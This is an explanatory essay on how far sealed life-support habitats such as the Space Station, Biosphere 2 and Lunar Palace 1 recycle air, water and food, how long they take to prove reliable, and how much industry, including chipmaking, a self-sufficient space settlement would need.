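The Space Station is the only one of these habitats in space. It recycles nearly all its water but much less of anything else. According to NASA, the station used to recover 93–94% of its water, from urine, sweat and moisture in the breath. A newer unit raised the total to 98% by recovering most of the water from the salty brine that distilling urine leaves behind.

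Oxygen is a different matter. The station makes it by splitting water with electricity, which also produces hydrogen. From 2010 to 2017, a device called a Sabatier reactor combined that hydrogen with the crew's carbon dioxide to get some of the water back:

splitting water: 2 H<sub>2</sub>O → O<sub>2</sub> + 2 H<sub>2</sub>

Sabatier reaction: CO<sub>2</sub> + 4 H<sub>2</sub> → CH<sub>4</sub> + 2 H<sub>2</sub>O

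The crew breathe out nearly one molecule of carbon dioxide for every molecule of oxygen they use. Splitting water to make each molecule of oxygen also produces two of hydrogen, but the reactor needs four to convert each molecule of carbon dioxide. The hydrogen runs out when only about half of the carbon dioxide has reacted, and the carbon in that half is lost when the resulting methane is vented into space.

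The station has not recovered even that half since its reactor stopped in October 2017. Ridley, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *International Space Station as a Testbed for Exploration Environmental Control*, expected an improved version to be ready in early 2026. But O'Sullivan, Kohl and colleagues wrote in May 2026, in *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*, that the station was still venting its carbon dioxide into space. A further device would split the methane and return its hydrogen to the reactor, leaving solid carbon.

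Making oxygen uses more than ten times as much water as the recycling equipment loses at 98% recovery. An astronaut needs about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, which takes 0.95 kilograms of water to make, while the equipment loses only about 0.08 of the roughly four kilograms of water an astronaut uses each day. The body replaces about half of the water used for oxygen by producing extra water from food, but all the food comes from Earth.

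### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The table gives the main results. Biosphere 2, a huge greenhouse in Arizona, is there for scale.

| Habitat | Crew and time | Regenerated | From outside or store |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, 315 m³ | 2–3 people; 6, 4 and 5 months | All air and water; up to 93% of plant foods | Animal foods; about 400 kW of power |
| Biosphere 2, 12,700 m² | 8 people; 2 years | Most air, water and food | Some oxygen; 700 kW on average, besides sunlight |
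| NASA test project | 1 person for 15 days; 4 people for up to 91 | Air and water | Nearly all food; power |
| Lunar Palace 1, 2014 | 3 people; 105 days | All oxygen and water; 55% of food by dry weight | Remaining food; power |
| Shenzhen, six cabins | 4 people; 180 days | All oxygen; about 99% of water; 55–70% of food | Remaining food; power |
| Lunar Palace 1, 500 m³ | 4 people at a time; 370 days | All oxygen and water; 73% of food by dry weight | Remaining food; power |
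| Space Station, 2026 | Changing crews | About 98% of water; no oxygen from carbon dioxide | All food; water; spare parts |

"Closure" has more than one meaning. Ellery says Biosphere 2 had "effectively 100% material closure", meaning that almost no matter passed through its walls, not that the habitat turned all of its waste back into air, water and food.

Where closure does measure recycling, the result depends heavily on how much water is counted. The 86% figure for a base that recycles all its water and oxygen but none of its food leaves out washing water. The Lunar Palace crews used about 18.6 kilograms of water each per day, including washing. With that amount counted, the same base would reach 97% without growing any food. Growing 73% of the food would raise it only to about 99%. The reported 98.2% is a little lower, perhaps because it counts food by fresh weight or includes other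 losses.

A total by mass can also hide the loss of a particular element. A person's daily food contains roughly 15 grams of nitrogen, less than a tenth of a percent of the 20 kilograms that each Lunar Palace resident used per day. A habitat could lose all of this nitrogen every day without much change in its closure, but its crops would eventually fail. Whether the nitrogen returns to the crops depends on how the habitat treats waste. *Development of Nitrogen Recycling Strategies for Bioregenerative Life Support Systems in Space* describes how the BIOS-3 team fed urine straight to the crops, while a Japanese facility, CEEF, burned urine, faeces and crop waste to recover carbon dioxide for the plants. Recovering nitrogen after burning needs a separate process. CEEF grew 92–95% of the food for two people, the highest share of any of these experiments, though only for 28 days.

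The recycling percentages don't include power. BIOS-3 drew 400 kilowatts from a hydroelectric plant on the Yenisei, or 200 kilowatts per person with two people inside, and used the river for cooling. Modern LED lamps would need much less power, but a settlement growing food under lamps would still need a large power station and radiators to shed the heat.

Leaks are easy to underestimate on Earth because the air pressure outside is almost the same as inside. BIOS-3, which used two air tanks to keep the pressures matched, leaked about 0.02% of its volume a day, and Lunar Palace 1 leaked 0.043%. On the Moon, the full pressure of the cabin would push air out through every gap. Even at 0.043% a day, a 500-cubic-metre cabin would lose about 94 kilograms of air a year, including 71 kilograms of nitrogen.

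The percentages also exclude spare parts. O'Sullivan and colleagues estimate that an astronaut consumes 5.74 kilograms of oxygen, water and food a day, while a mission needs about 30 to 50 kilograms of supplies per astronaut per day, including fuel, clothing, medicines and equipment. Perfect recycling of air, water and food would therefore replace less than a fifth of the supplies.

### What the last 2% weighs

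Even a very closed loop needs regular additions, and the amount is easy to work out:

yearly make-up = people × daily use per person × (1 − loop closure) × 365

Suppose each person uses 10 kilograms of air, water and food a day, and the settlement recycles 98% of it. Each person would then need 0.2 kilograms of new material a day, or 73 kilograms a year, and a city of a million would need 73,000 tonnes. Recycling 99.8% would cut the city's total to 7,300 tonnes a year. If people used 20 kilograms a day, as in Lunar Palace 1, both totals would double.

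Ellery proposes filling such gaps from local materials, which should work well for water and oxygen. If the 73 kilograms missing per person each year were all water, and lunar ground near the poles contained 5.6% ice, as the plume from NASA's 2009 impact suggested, replacing that water would require processing about 1.3 tonnes of ground. Oxygen is easier still, because most lunar rock contains plenty of it.

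But the losses in the experiments were mostly food, not water or oxygen. If a person eats 641 grams of dry food a day, the 27% that Lunar Palace 1 didn't produce is about 0.17 kilograms, nearly all of the 0.2 kilograms in the example. Food is largely carbon, with a small but essential amount of nitrogen, and both are very scarce on the Moon. Phosphorus, sulphur and potassium are also hard to extract there.

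Lunar soil contains roughly 100 parts per million of carbon. If the 73 kilograms were dry food, about 33 kilograms would be carbon. Getting that much would mean processing about 330 tonnes of soil per person per year, even with perfect extraction, or 330 million tonnes a year for a million people. The polar ice also contains some carbon dioxide and ammonia and might be a much better source, but nobody knows how much of them is there.

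The settlement's own waste may be an easier source of carbon. In Lunar Palace 1, the fermenter left about a third of the solid waste undecomposed, with its carbon still inside. The crew could make up for this with food from outside, and the operators had to remove a matching amount of waste to keep the system in balance. A settlement cut off from Earth couldn't import food, so it would have to reuse the carbon in its straw and sewage to grow new crops.

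## What breaks in sealed habitats, and how long does it take to prove one reliable?

Most of the recycling experiments lasted six months or less, and the longest Chinese one ran for just over a year. Biosphere 2, the huge greenhouse in Arizona, kept eight people sealed in for two years from September 1991. Sixteen months in, its air held so little oxygen that the managers had to pump more in, and the crew still didn't know where the missing oxygen had gone. A six-month test would have ended while there was still enough oxygen to breathe comfortably.

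### Two years under glass

Space Biospheres Ventures, a private company, built Biosphere 2 as a working model of Earth's biosphere and as practice for settlements in space. The 1.27-hectare structure held a rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a marsh, a small ocean with a coral reef, a farm and living quarters. The company planned about a hundred years of research there (Nelson, Dempster and colleagues, 1994, *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System*). Electricity, heating and cooling came from outside, but hardly any air did. A steel liner sealed the ground, and two expandable chambers, called "lungs", let the air expand and contract with the weather without straining the seals. Dempster, who invented the lungs, calculated in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* (2008) that all the leaks together were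 equivalent to one hole 19 millimetres across.

Dempster gives the volume as 200,000 cubic metres. (The figure of 200 cubic metres in Martin, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *A paradigm of fragile Earth in Priestley's bell jar*, is a thousand times too small. It seems to come from a misprint in Allen and Nelson (1999), in *Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)*. That much air would have held only about a week's oxygen for the crew.)

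*Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (Silverstone and Nelson, 1996) reports that the farm grew about 80% of the crew's food on 2,000 square metres. Stored grain made up part of the difference, according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*. In the first month each person got about 1,800 kilocalories a day while doing a lot of farm work. Within six months the crew members had lost between 9% and 22% of their weight, and the heaviest eventually dropped from 94.5 to 67.5 kilograms. Rations then improved a little, and most weights steadied.

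Lack of light caused much of the trouble. The glass and its frame blocked more than half of the sunshine, and both winters were unusually cloudy. One wheat crop received 2.6 times as much light per day as another and yielded six times as much grain. Pests caused the rest. Microscopic broad mites attacked the potatoes, beans and peppers, and the crew couldn't use ordinary pesticides because the chemicals would soon have ended up in their air and drinking water. They released six species of predatory mite, but none maintained its population. In the second year a root disease appeared in the grain, worms infested the roots of other crops, and yields of rice, wheat and sorghum fell by roughly a third, though this was partly because the second winter was darker. Growing, processing and cooking food took about 45% of the crew's working time.

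More than a third of the plant and animal species in Biosphere 2 died out, including most of the vertebrates and all the pollinating insects, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *A desert experiment gone awry*. Vines, cockroaches and ants flourished. Nelson (2018), one of the eight crew members, replies in *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2* that the designers deliberately included more species than they expected to survive, so that if one failed another could do its job. This is a fair point about the total, but it doesn't cover the pollinators, because no spare species was left to take over.

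Some of these problems were easy to fix. Engineers added lamps and more planting space before a second crew of seven entered in March 1994, and Allen and Nelson say that this crew grew all the food it needed for six months. According to The New York Times (2019), the mission effectively ended when Mark Van Thillo of the first crew and a companion broke in during a dispute over management. They opened five of the doors and smashed glass panels in the ventilation system, saying they feared for the safety of those inside.

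### Where the oxygen went

Oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 18% in five months, then more slowly to just over 14% by January 1993, which provides about as little oxygen per breath as air at 4,000 metres. The managers pumped in enough oxygen to raise the level to 19.5%, but it fell to 18.3% over the remaining eight months.

The fall in oxygen was puzzling because carbon dioxide didn't rise to match. People, animals and microbes use up oxygen and give off about the same volume of carbon dioxide, and plants do the reverse. If the only cause had been breathing and decay outpacing the plants, carbon dioxide should have risen by about six percentage points, well past the 4% that safety authorities consider dangerous to life. It peaked at about 0.4%. So something was removing carbon dioxide from the air, along with the oxygen it contained. One possible cause was a chemical scrubber that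 the crew ran in the dark months, but *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions* (1993), a message posted from inside that January, estimated that the scrubber accounted for only about a fifth of the oxygen loss.

Severinghaus and colleagues solved it in *Oxygen Loss in Biosphere 2* (1994), by tracing carbon isotopes to the bare concrete inside the building. The loss had two steps:

microbes in the soil: CH<sub>2</sub>O + O<sub>2</sub> → CO<sub>2</sub> + H<sub>2</sub>O

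concrete: CO<sub>2</sub> + Ca(OH)<sub>2</sub> → CaCO<sub>3</sub> + H<sub>2</sub>O

The microbes turned organic matter (CH<sub>2</sub>O) into carbon dioxide, and calcium hydroxide in the concrete turned the carbon dioxide into solid calcium carbonate, which plants could not use. The designers had deliberately stocked the soil with organic matter. The Biosphere Foundation's *BIO2 Scientific and Engineering Accomplishments 1991-1993* (2014) explains that trees need this carbon to grow for decades.

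By the figures in Nelson and colleagues, the air lost about 13 tonnes of oxygen in sixteen months, roughly four times what eight people would breathe in that time. Turning that much oxygen into carbon dioxide takes about five tonnes of carbon. The soil held 540 tonnes of organic carbon, so microbes only had to use up about 1% of it beyond what the plants replaced.

The designers left the concrete unsealed even though they had worried about oxygen. Allen and Nelson list about a dozen dangers they meant to watch for, including oxygen levels that were too high or too low.

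A leakier building would have hidden the whole thing. Dempster models the oxygen level *C* like this:

change in *C* per day = (outside level − *C*) × daily leak rate − daily loss inside

Oxygen in Biosphere 2 fell by an average of 0.014 percentage points a day. If the habitat had exchanged 1% of its air with the outside every day, oxygen would have levelled off at about 19.5%, 1.4 points below the outside air. Some NASA plant chambers leaked between 2% and 10% of their air a day. BIOS-3 and Lunar Palace 1 were tight enough to reveal a loss this slow, given time. On the Moon a leak lets air out but never in, so a fault concealed by a leaky test on Earth would appear there with no incoming air to offset it.

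### Why small worlds drift

Earth has the same chemistry, but far more air and water to dilute any imbalance. The table compares the two, using figures from Nelson (2018) and Nelson and colleagues.

| | Earth | Biosphere 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon in soil for each unit in the air | 2 | Over 5,000 |
| Carbon in living things for each unit in the air | 1 | 100 |
| Time carbon dioxide stays in the air | About 3 years | 1 to 4 days |
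| Time water vapour stays in the air | 9 days | About 4 hours |
| Time water stays in the ocean | Over 3,000 years | About 3 years |

Biosphere 2's air held so little carbon that small changes in the plants or soil could greatly alter its carbon dioxide level. At 1,500 parts per million, the carbon dioxide contained only about 100 kilograms of carbon. The level could swing by 600 parts per million between day and night, and even a passing cloud showed up on the crew's graphs. The monthly average was 2,466 parts per million in December 1991 and 1,060 the following June. A compact lunar habitat would have even less air per person. Ellery concludes that artificial life support needs much more precise control than Earth's because it lacks Earth's capacity to buffer changes.

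A sealed habitat is harder to control when it responds slowly to corrections. Each field in Biosphere 2 gave three or four crops a year, so after a failed harvest the crew had to wait three or four months for the next one, and their potatoes kept for two months at most. In the rice paddies, continuous flooding let toxic gases build up in the water, and the yield fell in the second year. Fixing this meant drying the fields completely for three months, during which they could grow no rice.

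Some changes are too slow for a short test to catch. In Biosphere 2, nitrous oxide rose by about 40 parts per million a year. On Earth, ultraviolet light breaks the gas down high in the atmosphere, but Biosphere 2 had no upper atmosphere and its glass blocked nearly all ultraviolet. Macmillan reports that the gas reached a level that could interfere with vitamin B12 and harm the brain. At the same rate, a settlement would have about 2,000 parts per million after fifty years. Removing the gas may not be difficult, but settlers would have to detect it first.

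Drift can also be sudden or irreversible. *Synthetic Ecosystems* (Solé, Maull and colleagues, 2024) describes ecological communities as having several alternative states, with breakpoints between them. A pest can stay rare for years and then take over, and removing the trigger may not restore the old balance.

### Machines and their spares

Machines can fail much faster than ecosystems. If the cooling in Biosphere 2 had stopped on a summer day, the temperature could have passed 60°C within hours. The building had 120 pumps and 50 air handlers, and the crew had a workshop with a lathe, a milling machine and enough parts to rebuild pumps up to four times. The crew spent a combined total of about 30 hours a week on repairs, less than the planners had expected, and most of that time was spent on corroded sensors and wiring.

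The Space Station has a longer record, and its equipment for handling carbon dioxide has had persistent problems. The main unit traps the gas in beads of zeolite, a porous mineral. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the beads crumble into dust, which blocks the bed and can escape into the cabin. The station used this type for about twenty years before a sturdier version arrived in 2021. The reactor that made water from carbon dioxide failed because its catalyst became contaminated. Some stored medicines, including ibuprofen, have also proved unstable after spaceflight. None of this has endangered the station, which receives eight or nine deliveries a year.

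Without deliveries, a crew has to guess in advance what will break. Suppose one kind of pump fails twice, on average, between ships. Two spares would often be too few. If failures are random, the crew needs six for a 99% chance of having enough. A habitat with a hundred different critical parts, each stocked to 99%, has only a 37% chance of having enough of every part. Habitats can carry fewer spares if they share them. Ten habitats that use the same pump and expect 20 failures between them need 31 spares for the same 99% chance, about half as many per habitat.

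The best-known study of this problem is *An Independent Assessment of the Technical Feasibility of the Mars One Mission Plan*, published in 2014 by Sydney Do and colleagues at MIT. Mars One was a Dutch company that wanted to land four people permanently on Mars in the mid-2020s and send four more every 26 months. Do's team simulated the settlement's life support, calculated the freight, and found that after 130 months, or five launch windows, spare parts would make up 62% of the mass delivered from Earth.

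Spares take up a growing share of the cargo because each ship brings the same amount of new equipment while the total to maintain keeps growing. Suppose, as an illustration, that every ship brings one tonne of new equipment and a third of everything installed wears out before the next ship. The first tonne needs a third of a tonne of spares. By the fifth ship there are five tonnes to maintain, which need 1.67 tonnes of spares, or 63% of the cargo.

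Most of the publicity went to a different result. In the simulation, crops big enough to feed everyone gave off so much oxygen that it became a fire hazard. Removing it used up the nitrogen that kept the habitat at pressure, and the first simulated crew member died after about 68 days. Bas Lansdorp, who ran Mars One, objected that equipment for taking oxygen out of air already exists. It does on Earth, where Martin and colleagues used three commercial machines to lower the oxygen in their plant-filled box to 12.4% before their volunteer went in. Nobody had built a version for space, but the problem looks like a design flaw engineers could fix.

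The result about spares is harder to dismiss, and Lansdorp conceded that spares were a real problem. The 62% figure may be too high, because it relies on failure rates from Space Station equipment, and the station's crews often replace a whole assembly when one small part has failed. Better designs would also cut the mass, as would making the heavier parts on Mars. These objections are reasonable and would lower the figure, but a settlement that makes none of its own parts would still need more freight for every machine it adds.

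### Counting the years of proof

How long would a habitat have to run before people could trust it without any ships? The simplest case is a fault that is equally likely to strike at any time. If such faults occur on average once every *M* years, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is *e*<sup>−*T*/*M*</sup>. That chance drops to 10% when

*T* = *M* × ln 10 ≈ 2.3 *M*

If a habitat runs for 2.3 *M* years without a fault, engineers can say with 90% confidence that its mean time between failures is at least *M* years. Showing a mean of at least 50 years therefore takes 115 years of running without a fault. Engineers could reach that total in one year by running 115 identical habitats at once.

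A habitat that averages 50 years between failures has only a 37% chance of getting through 50 years without one. For a 90% chance, the average has to be about 475 years.

| Mean time between failures to prove, at 90% confidence | Habitat-years needed if none fails | If one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12 | 19 |
| 50 years | 115 | 194 |
| 475 years | 1,094 | 1,850 |

The evidence so far is tiny by comparison. BIOS-3, both Lunar Palace experiments, the Shenzhen test and the two Biosphere 2 missions had people inside for a total of about five and a half years. Pooling them is generous, since the designs were all different and most of the crews ate some food from outside. If we count the oxygen loss as the only failure, the combined record supports a mean time between failures of about 1.4 years.

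The assumption behind the formula fails when parts wear or conditions slowly drift. If a seal hardens or a salt builds up in the soil until something fails in year 20, then 115 habitats, or even a million, would all pass a one-year test. Biosphere 2's oxygen had fallen to around 16% after twelve months. A hundred copies would have shown the same decline, but none would yet have needed rescuing.

Dempster's own view is that the tests should last as long as the habitats would have to, meaning "years, even decades or more". Accelerated tests are the way around that, where they work. Heat speeds up many kinds of chemical ageing by a factor of

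*e*<sup>(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*<sub>use</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>test</sub>)</sup>

where *E* is the energy barrier of the reaction, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvins. With a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, which is a plausible value for electronics, running a part at 65°C instead of 25°C ages it about 25 times as fast. Twenty years then take less than ten months. This only works if heat causes the same damage that time would, and the way to check is to compare the hot parts with some that have really aged. For pumps, seals and chips there are plenty of old ones on Earth to compare. Nobody can run a wheat field, its soil microbes and its diseases at 25 times the normal speed.

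### What better AI could change

Fast, routine control is the easiest thing to improve, and simple automation already does it fairly well. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that feedback systems in the Shenzhen test kept carbon dioxide between 300 and 700 parts per million for 180 days, with people stepping in during maintenance. Levels were much steadier than in Biosphere 2. Biosphere 2 had what its builders called an artificial intelligence program for scheduling maintenance, but it proved too complicated and slow. A capable AI could monitor every sensor and leaf at once and adjust the lights before a swing in carbon dioxide built up. It would still depend on the sensors, which were the parts that corroded most in Biosphere 2.

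Diagnosis could become much faster too. Sixteen months in, the crew still had two leading theories about where the oxygen was going. One, which was close, was that oxidation in the soil turned it into carbon dioxide, which was then lost as a solid. An AI that tallied the carbon and oxygen every day could have noticed within weeks that carbon dioxide was going missing, and pointed to the concrete soon afterwards. Sealing the concrete is a cheap repair if done early. The AI could have detected the problem only after the drift began, unless it had thought of concrete at the design stage, which is quite possible for a system with expert knowledge of building materials and soil.

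Simulation has the same uses and limits. Hawkins (2023), the lead developer of a habitat simulator, describes adding Biosphere 2's soil and concrete to it so that oxygen would fall as it did in the real habitat. He could do so because others had already found the cause and measured the soil's respiration. A simulation in 1990 would have included concrete only if someone had suspected that it mattered. AI could search through thousands of possible causes, and cheap experiments could test the likely ones. That would still leave the interactions that no human or AI had thought to include.

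If robots make building cheap, 115 or even a thousand copies of a habitat could be tested in parallel, and random faults would no longer be the slow part of proving it reliable. Redundancy further reduces the testing needed. If two habitats, each large enough for everyone, each fail once in five years and take a month to repair, both would be out of action together only about once in 150 years. Proving the five-year figure takes just 12 habitat-years of testing.

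That calculation assumes that failures are independent, and in a settlement they often won't be. The same crop disease, faulty software update or bad batch of seals could disable both habitats at once. If that happens once every 50 years, the pair fails about every 37 years, and the extra habitat helps much less than it seemed to. Using different crops and designs in each habitat makes shared failures rarer, but it also requires more kinds of spares and leaves fewer years of testing for each design.

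People could move into a settlement before the slowest tests finished. Engineers could start habitats on Earth several years before the ones in space and keep them running, so that most faults caused by aging would appear first on Earth, where help is near. Tests on Earth can't reproduce low gravity or years of exposure to lunar dust, so some faults would still appear first in the settlement. If a fault takes 20 years to develop and no accelerated test reveals it, a habitat sealed in 2028 wouldn't show it until 2048, and the settlement would need ships in reserve until then.

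## How much industry must a settlement have to need nothing from Earth?

Even in a habitat that has passed every test, pumps and lamps will wear out. Once ships stop coming from Earth, the settlement has to make the replacements, the machines that make them, and the machines that make those machines. In 1980 a NASA summer study looked for a small set of equipment that could do all of this. The resulting design, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), was for a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself.

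Nobody has built this design. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), four of the study's 65 participants produced it, after forming their own team when NASA's head, Robert Frosch, pressed for it in the third week of the ten-week study. They proposed starting with a robot arm that assembles another arm from ready-made sections, then moving to smaller and smaller parts, but NASA never funded the work.

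### A factory that copies itself

In the design, robots dig lunar soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. A chemical section dissolves the minerals in acid to extract metals and other elements, a fabrication section casts and cuts parts, and other robots assemble the parts into new machines.

| Part of the factory | Mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15–76 |
| Roof of solar cells | 22 |
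| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20 |
| Paving robots, which melt soil into floor slabs | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Fixed assembly robots, warehouse and vehicles | 2–3 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |

The factory's total mass is between 63 and 146 tonnes. Making a copy takes one year of working time. The study's growth table lists this as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops at night. The team chose 100 tonnes and one year as trial values, and based the mass partly on what NASA might be able to land. The design therefore doesn't show that a factory must weigh at least 100 tonnes, or that 100 tonnes would be enough.

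Its most lasting contribution is the distinction between three kinds of closure. A factory has closure of matter if it can make all its parts from local materials, closure of energy if it can power the whole process, and closure of information if it can control everything itself. A lunar factory run by computers on Earth could copy all its machines and still lack closure of information. AGI would help most with closure of information, but only if it runs on computers in the settlement. Closure of matter is harder, because the factory has to make every kind of part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough to replace what wears out.

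Any claim about closure depends on what the factory starts with. A robot that only had to put a fuse into an otherwise finished robot would "reproduce" very easily. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, quotes a description of a Japanese factory where robots build about 50 more robots a day and can run unsupervised for a month. The factory doesn't mine its own metal or make its own chips. Metzger also puts the closure of the 1980 design at only 80%, so a fifth of each new factory would still come from Earth, and a fully independent one would have to be heavier. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a factory that makes all its own components, but proving that it could would take a complete parts list, which they don't give.

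### Why the last few percent cost most

Part of the cost is digging. For each element in a machine,

soil per kilogram of machine = element's share of the machine ÷ (its share of the soil × the fraction recovered)

Suppose a machine is 1% copper. Soil from the Moon's dark plains contains about 14 parts per million of copper, and the study assumes that the factory recovers 93% of it. Each kilogram of machine then requires about 750 kilograms of soil to supply its copper. If aluminium could replace the copper gram for gram, about 160 grams of soil would be enough, because the soil is nearly 7% aluminium.

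Freitas and Gilbreath report that a factory could get over 90% of the material it needs from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Getting all of it would take 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, but nearly 3,000 for one that used 84 elements in the same proportions as American industry. They concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5–10%, which is sensible for a base, but a settlement that relied on those imports could not sustain itself if deliveries stopped.

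Each missing part can also create a need for others. A factory that can't make bearings needs a bearing grinder, and the grinder has a motor, a spindle and a gauge that the factory may not be able to make either. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper from Carleton University in Canada, puts the requirement plainly: full closure covers every component and every tool used to make the components. If each kind of part requires *m* new kinds on average, then

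kinds of part in the end = kinds at the start ÷ (1 − *m*)

If the list starts with 1,000 kinds, the total is 2,000 when *m* is 0.5, 10,000 when it is 0.9 and 100,000 when it is 0.99. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends. It does end on Earth, where industry makes all its own machines, but that shows only that a very large industry is enough. Freitas and Zachary (1981) wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown", and it is still unknown today.

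Several studies from around 1980 found that factories in space could make 90–96% of what they needed, and some engineers called the rest "vitamin parts". Most are light but demanding:

- Ball bearings need special steel and balls that are round to within a fraction of a micrometre.
- Rubber seals need carbon compounds, which are scarce on the Moon.
- Many catalysts contain platinum or palladium. At the concentration in lunar soil, one gram of palladium would take about 87 tonnes of soil.
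- The World Health Organization's list of essential medicines has more than 500 entries, many of which need their own manufacturing process.

A settlement that makes 96% of its equipment by mass could therefore still import most of the different kinds of things it uses.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan for lunar industry in which computer chips are the last thing to be made locally. The industry would first import whole machines, then boxes of electronics, then only the chips, until it had built the equipment to print its own. Metzger and colleagues argue that it can't import chips forever because the amount needed grows with the industry. If chips are 0.1% of the mass of new equipment, an industry that adds 100 tonnes of equipment a year has to import 100 kilograms of chips, and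 one that adds a million tonnes has to import 1,000 tonnes. A later section covers the paper's growth model.

### Tracing a microchip back to sand

An advanced chip is a piece of silicon, often no bigger than a fingernail, with billions of transistors. Making one takes about three months and can involve more than a thousand steps. For each layer, the factory coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive plastic, and projects a pattern of light onto it. A liquid washes away part of the photoresist, and gases then etch the exposed surface or add new material to it.

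Photoresist is a mixture of carbon-based chemicals. Mars has the carbon, but the settlement would need a sophisticated chemical industry to turn it into photoresist. The gases include fluorine compounds for etching, and phosphine and diborane, which add the traces of phosphorus and boron that control how silicon conducts. All of them have to be extremely pure, so the settlement would need equipment to make and purify each one, and pipes and valves that don't contaminate it.

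A lithography machine projects the pattern. The most advanced type makes extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, then focuses the light with mirrors smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre. These machines, made mainly by the Dutch company ASML, weigh about 180 tonnes each and have over 100,000 parts. NASA's entire planned lunar factory would have weighed 100 tonnes, including about three tonnes for making electronics.

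Chips are made in a clean room, because a speck of dust can ruin them. The room needs fine filters and a lot of ultrapure water, and on the Moon it would also have to keep out clinging, abrasive dust. The vacuum outside would help with steps that require a vacuum.

The wafer has a supply chain of its own. Furnaces first turn quartz into crude silicon, which reacts with hydrogen chloride:

Si + 3 HCl → SiHCl<sub>3</sub> + H<sub>2</sub>

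The product is a liquid that the plant can distil to near-perfect purity. Hot rods then turn it back into solid silicon with less than about one foreign atom in a billion. Another machine melts this silicon in a crucible of very pure quartz and slowly pulls out a single crystal, which saws and polishers turn into wafers. Silicon is plentiful on the Moon, where it makes up about a fifth of the soil, but purifying it and growing a nearly perfect crystal are difficult. Texas A&M University System's *CHIPS in Space* explains that defects in the crystal make transistors leak current and fail early. It also cites a review of 160 experiments in orbit, 86% of which produced better crystals than on Earth, so an orbital habitat might have an advantage at this one step.

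No country does all of this alone. The Texas A&M University System describes a supply chain that spans dozens of countries and hundreds of suppliers. The chain grew that large because each supplier could specialise in serving a world market, so we can't infer from its size how small a chain designed for a few thousand customers could be.

### Ways to need less

The settlement could make older chips. The main computer of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars uses a processor based on a desktop chip from 1997. Chips like that can run pumps, furnaces and vehicles, and making them takes ordinary ultraviolet light and lenses instead of exploding tin and nearly perfect mirrors. The settlement could also draw the circuit patterns directly onto wafers with an electron beam. This can take many hours for a wafer that ASML's machine would expose in under a minute, but that would be fast enough for a settlement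 that needs only a few thousand chips a year.

Old chips are far too slow for advanced AI, though. A settlement that relies on AI to replace its workers therefore depends on modern chips, which are the hardest product to make.

Alex Ellery, the Carleton engineer cited earlier for his work on lunar materials, would avoid chips altogether. He argues in *My Dastardly Plan to Colonise the Universe* that about ten basic materials could supply every function of a typical robotic spacecraft. Flywheels would replace batteries, glass fibre and porcelain would replace plastic as wire insulation, and vacuum tubes would replace transistors.

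Some of these substitutes are much worse than others. Aluminium can replace copper in wire with little penalty, since the wire has to be thicker but still weighs only about half as much. Vacuum tubes are a far worse substitute for microchips. ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945 with about 18,000 tubes, used around 150 kilowatts to do 5,000 additions a second. A modern AI processor does roughly 10<sup>15</sup> simpler operations a second. Enough copies of ENIAC to match one such processor would use over a thousand times as much power as all of humanity does. Much smaller tubes would need less power, but making them would require the same fine patterning that the tubes were meant to avoid.

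Ellery's plan also lacks assured local supplies of some metals and of salt. It needs tungsten, nickel and cobalt, which he hopes to find in asteroid fragments buried in lunar craters. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) states that adding asteroid material would remove the need for materials from Earth, but Ellery concedes that nobody knows how large these deposits are or where to find them. He would import salt, which provides sodium and chlorine for the chemical processes, and recycle it. If the settlement lost 1% of its salt a year, about 37% would remain after a century, so it would eventually have to extract both elements from local soil, where they are scarce.

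Using standard parts is an easier way to reduce the number of different things a settlement must make. Suppose it makes electric motors only in sizes that double in power from one to the next, and each machine gets the smallest motor that is powerful enough. If the machines' power needs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each step, the motors will be about 44% more powerful than necessary on average. They would require extra metal and electricity, and a flaw in one design would affect many more machines.

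A settlement can stockpile what it still can't make. Chips suit this well because they are light and keep for a long time. If a settlement uses 1,000 AI processors a year, each weighing two kilograms with its circuit board, a hundred years' supply weighs 200 tonnes. But if demand grows by 5% a year, that supply runs out in about 36 years, and if demand doubles every two years, it lasts about ten. A stockpile of any size only postpones dependence, but the delay is valuable if the settlement uses it to build a chip factory.

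### From 110 people to a billion

The settlement also needs people to run this industry. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) calculates that 110 would be enough on Mars. Gerard O'Neill proposed 10,000 people for his orbital colonies, Cosmic Robotics has the same number in mind for Mars, and Musk wants a million. The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010), thought that modern civilisation needs between 100 million and a billion. These numbers differ so widely partly because they are for different goals, from survival to maintaining modern civilisation.

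| Estimate | People | What they would keep going | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salotti | 110 | A simple settlement without computers or robots | Hours of work needed and available |
| O'Neill | 10,000 | Factories that sell solar power to Earth | Workforce of a profitable business |
| Cosmic Robotics | About 10,000 | A city built and run largely by robots | Company target |
| Musk | 1 million | A self-sustaining city on Mars | Goal of a transport plan |
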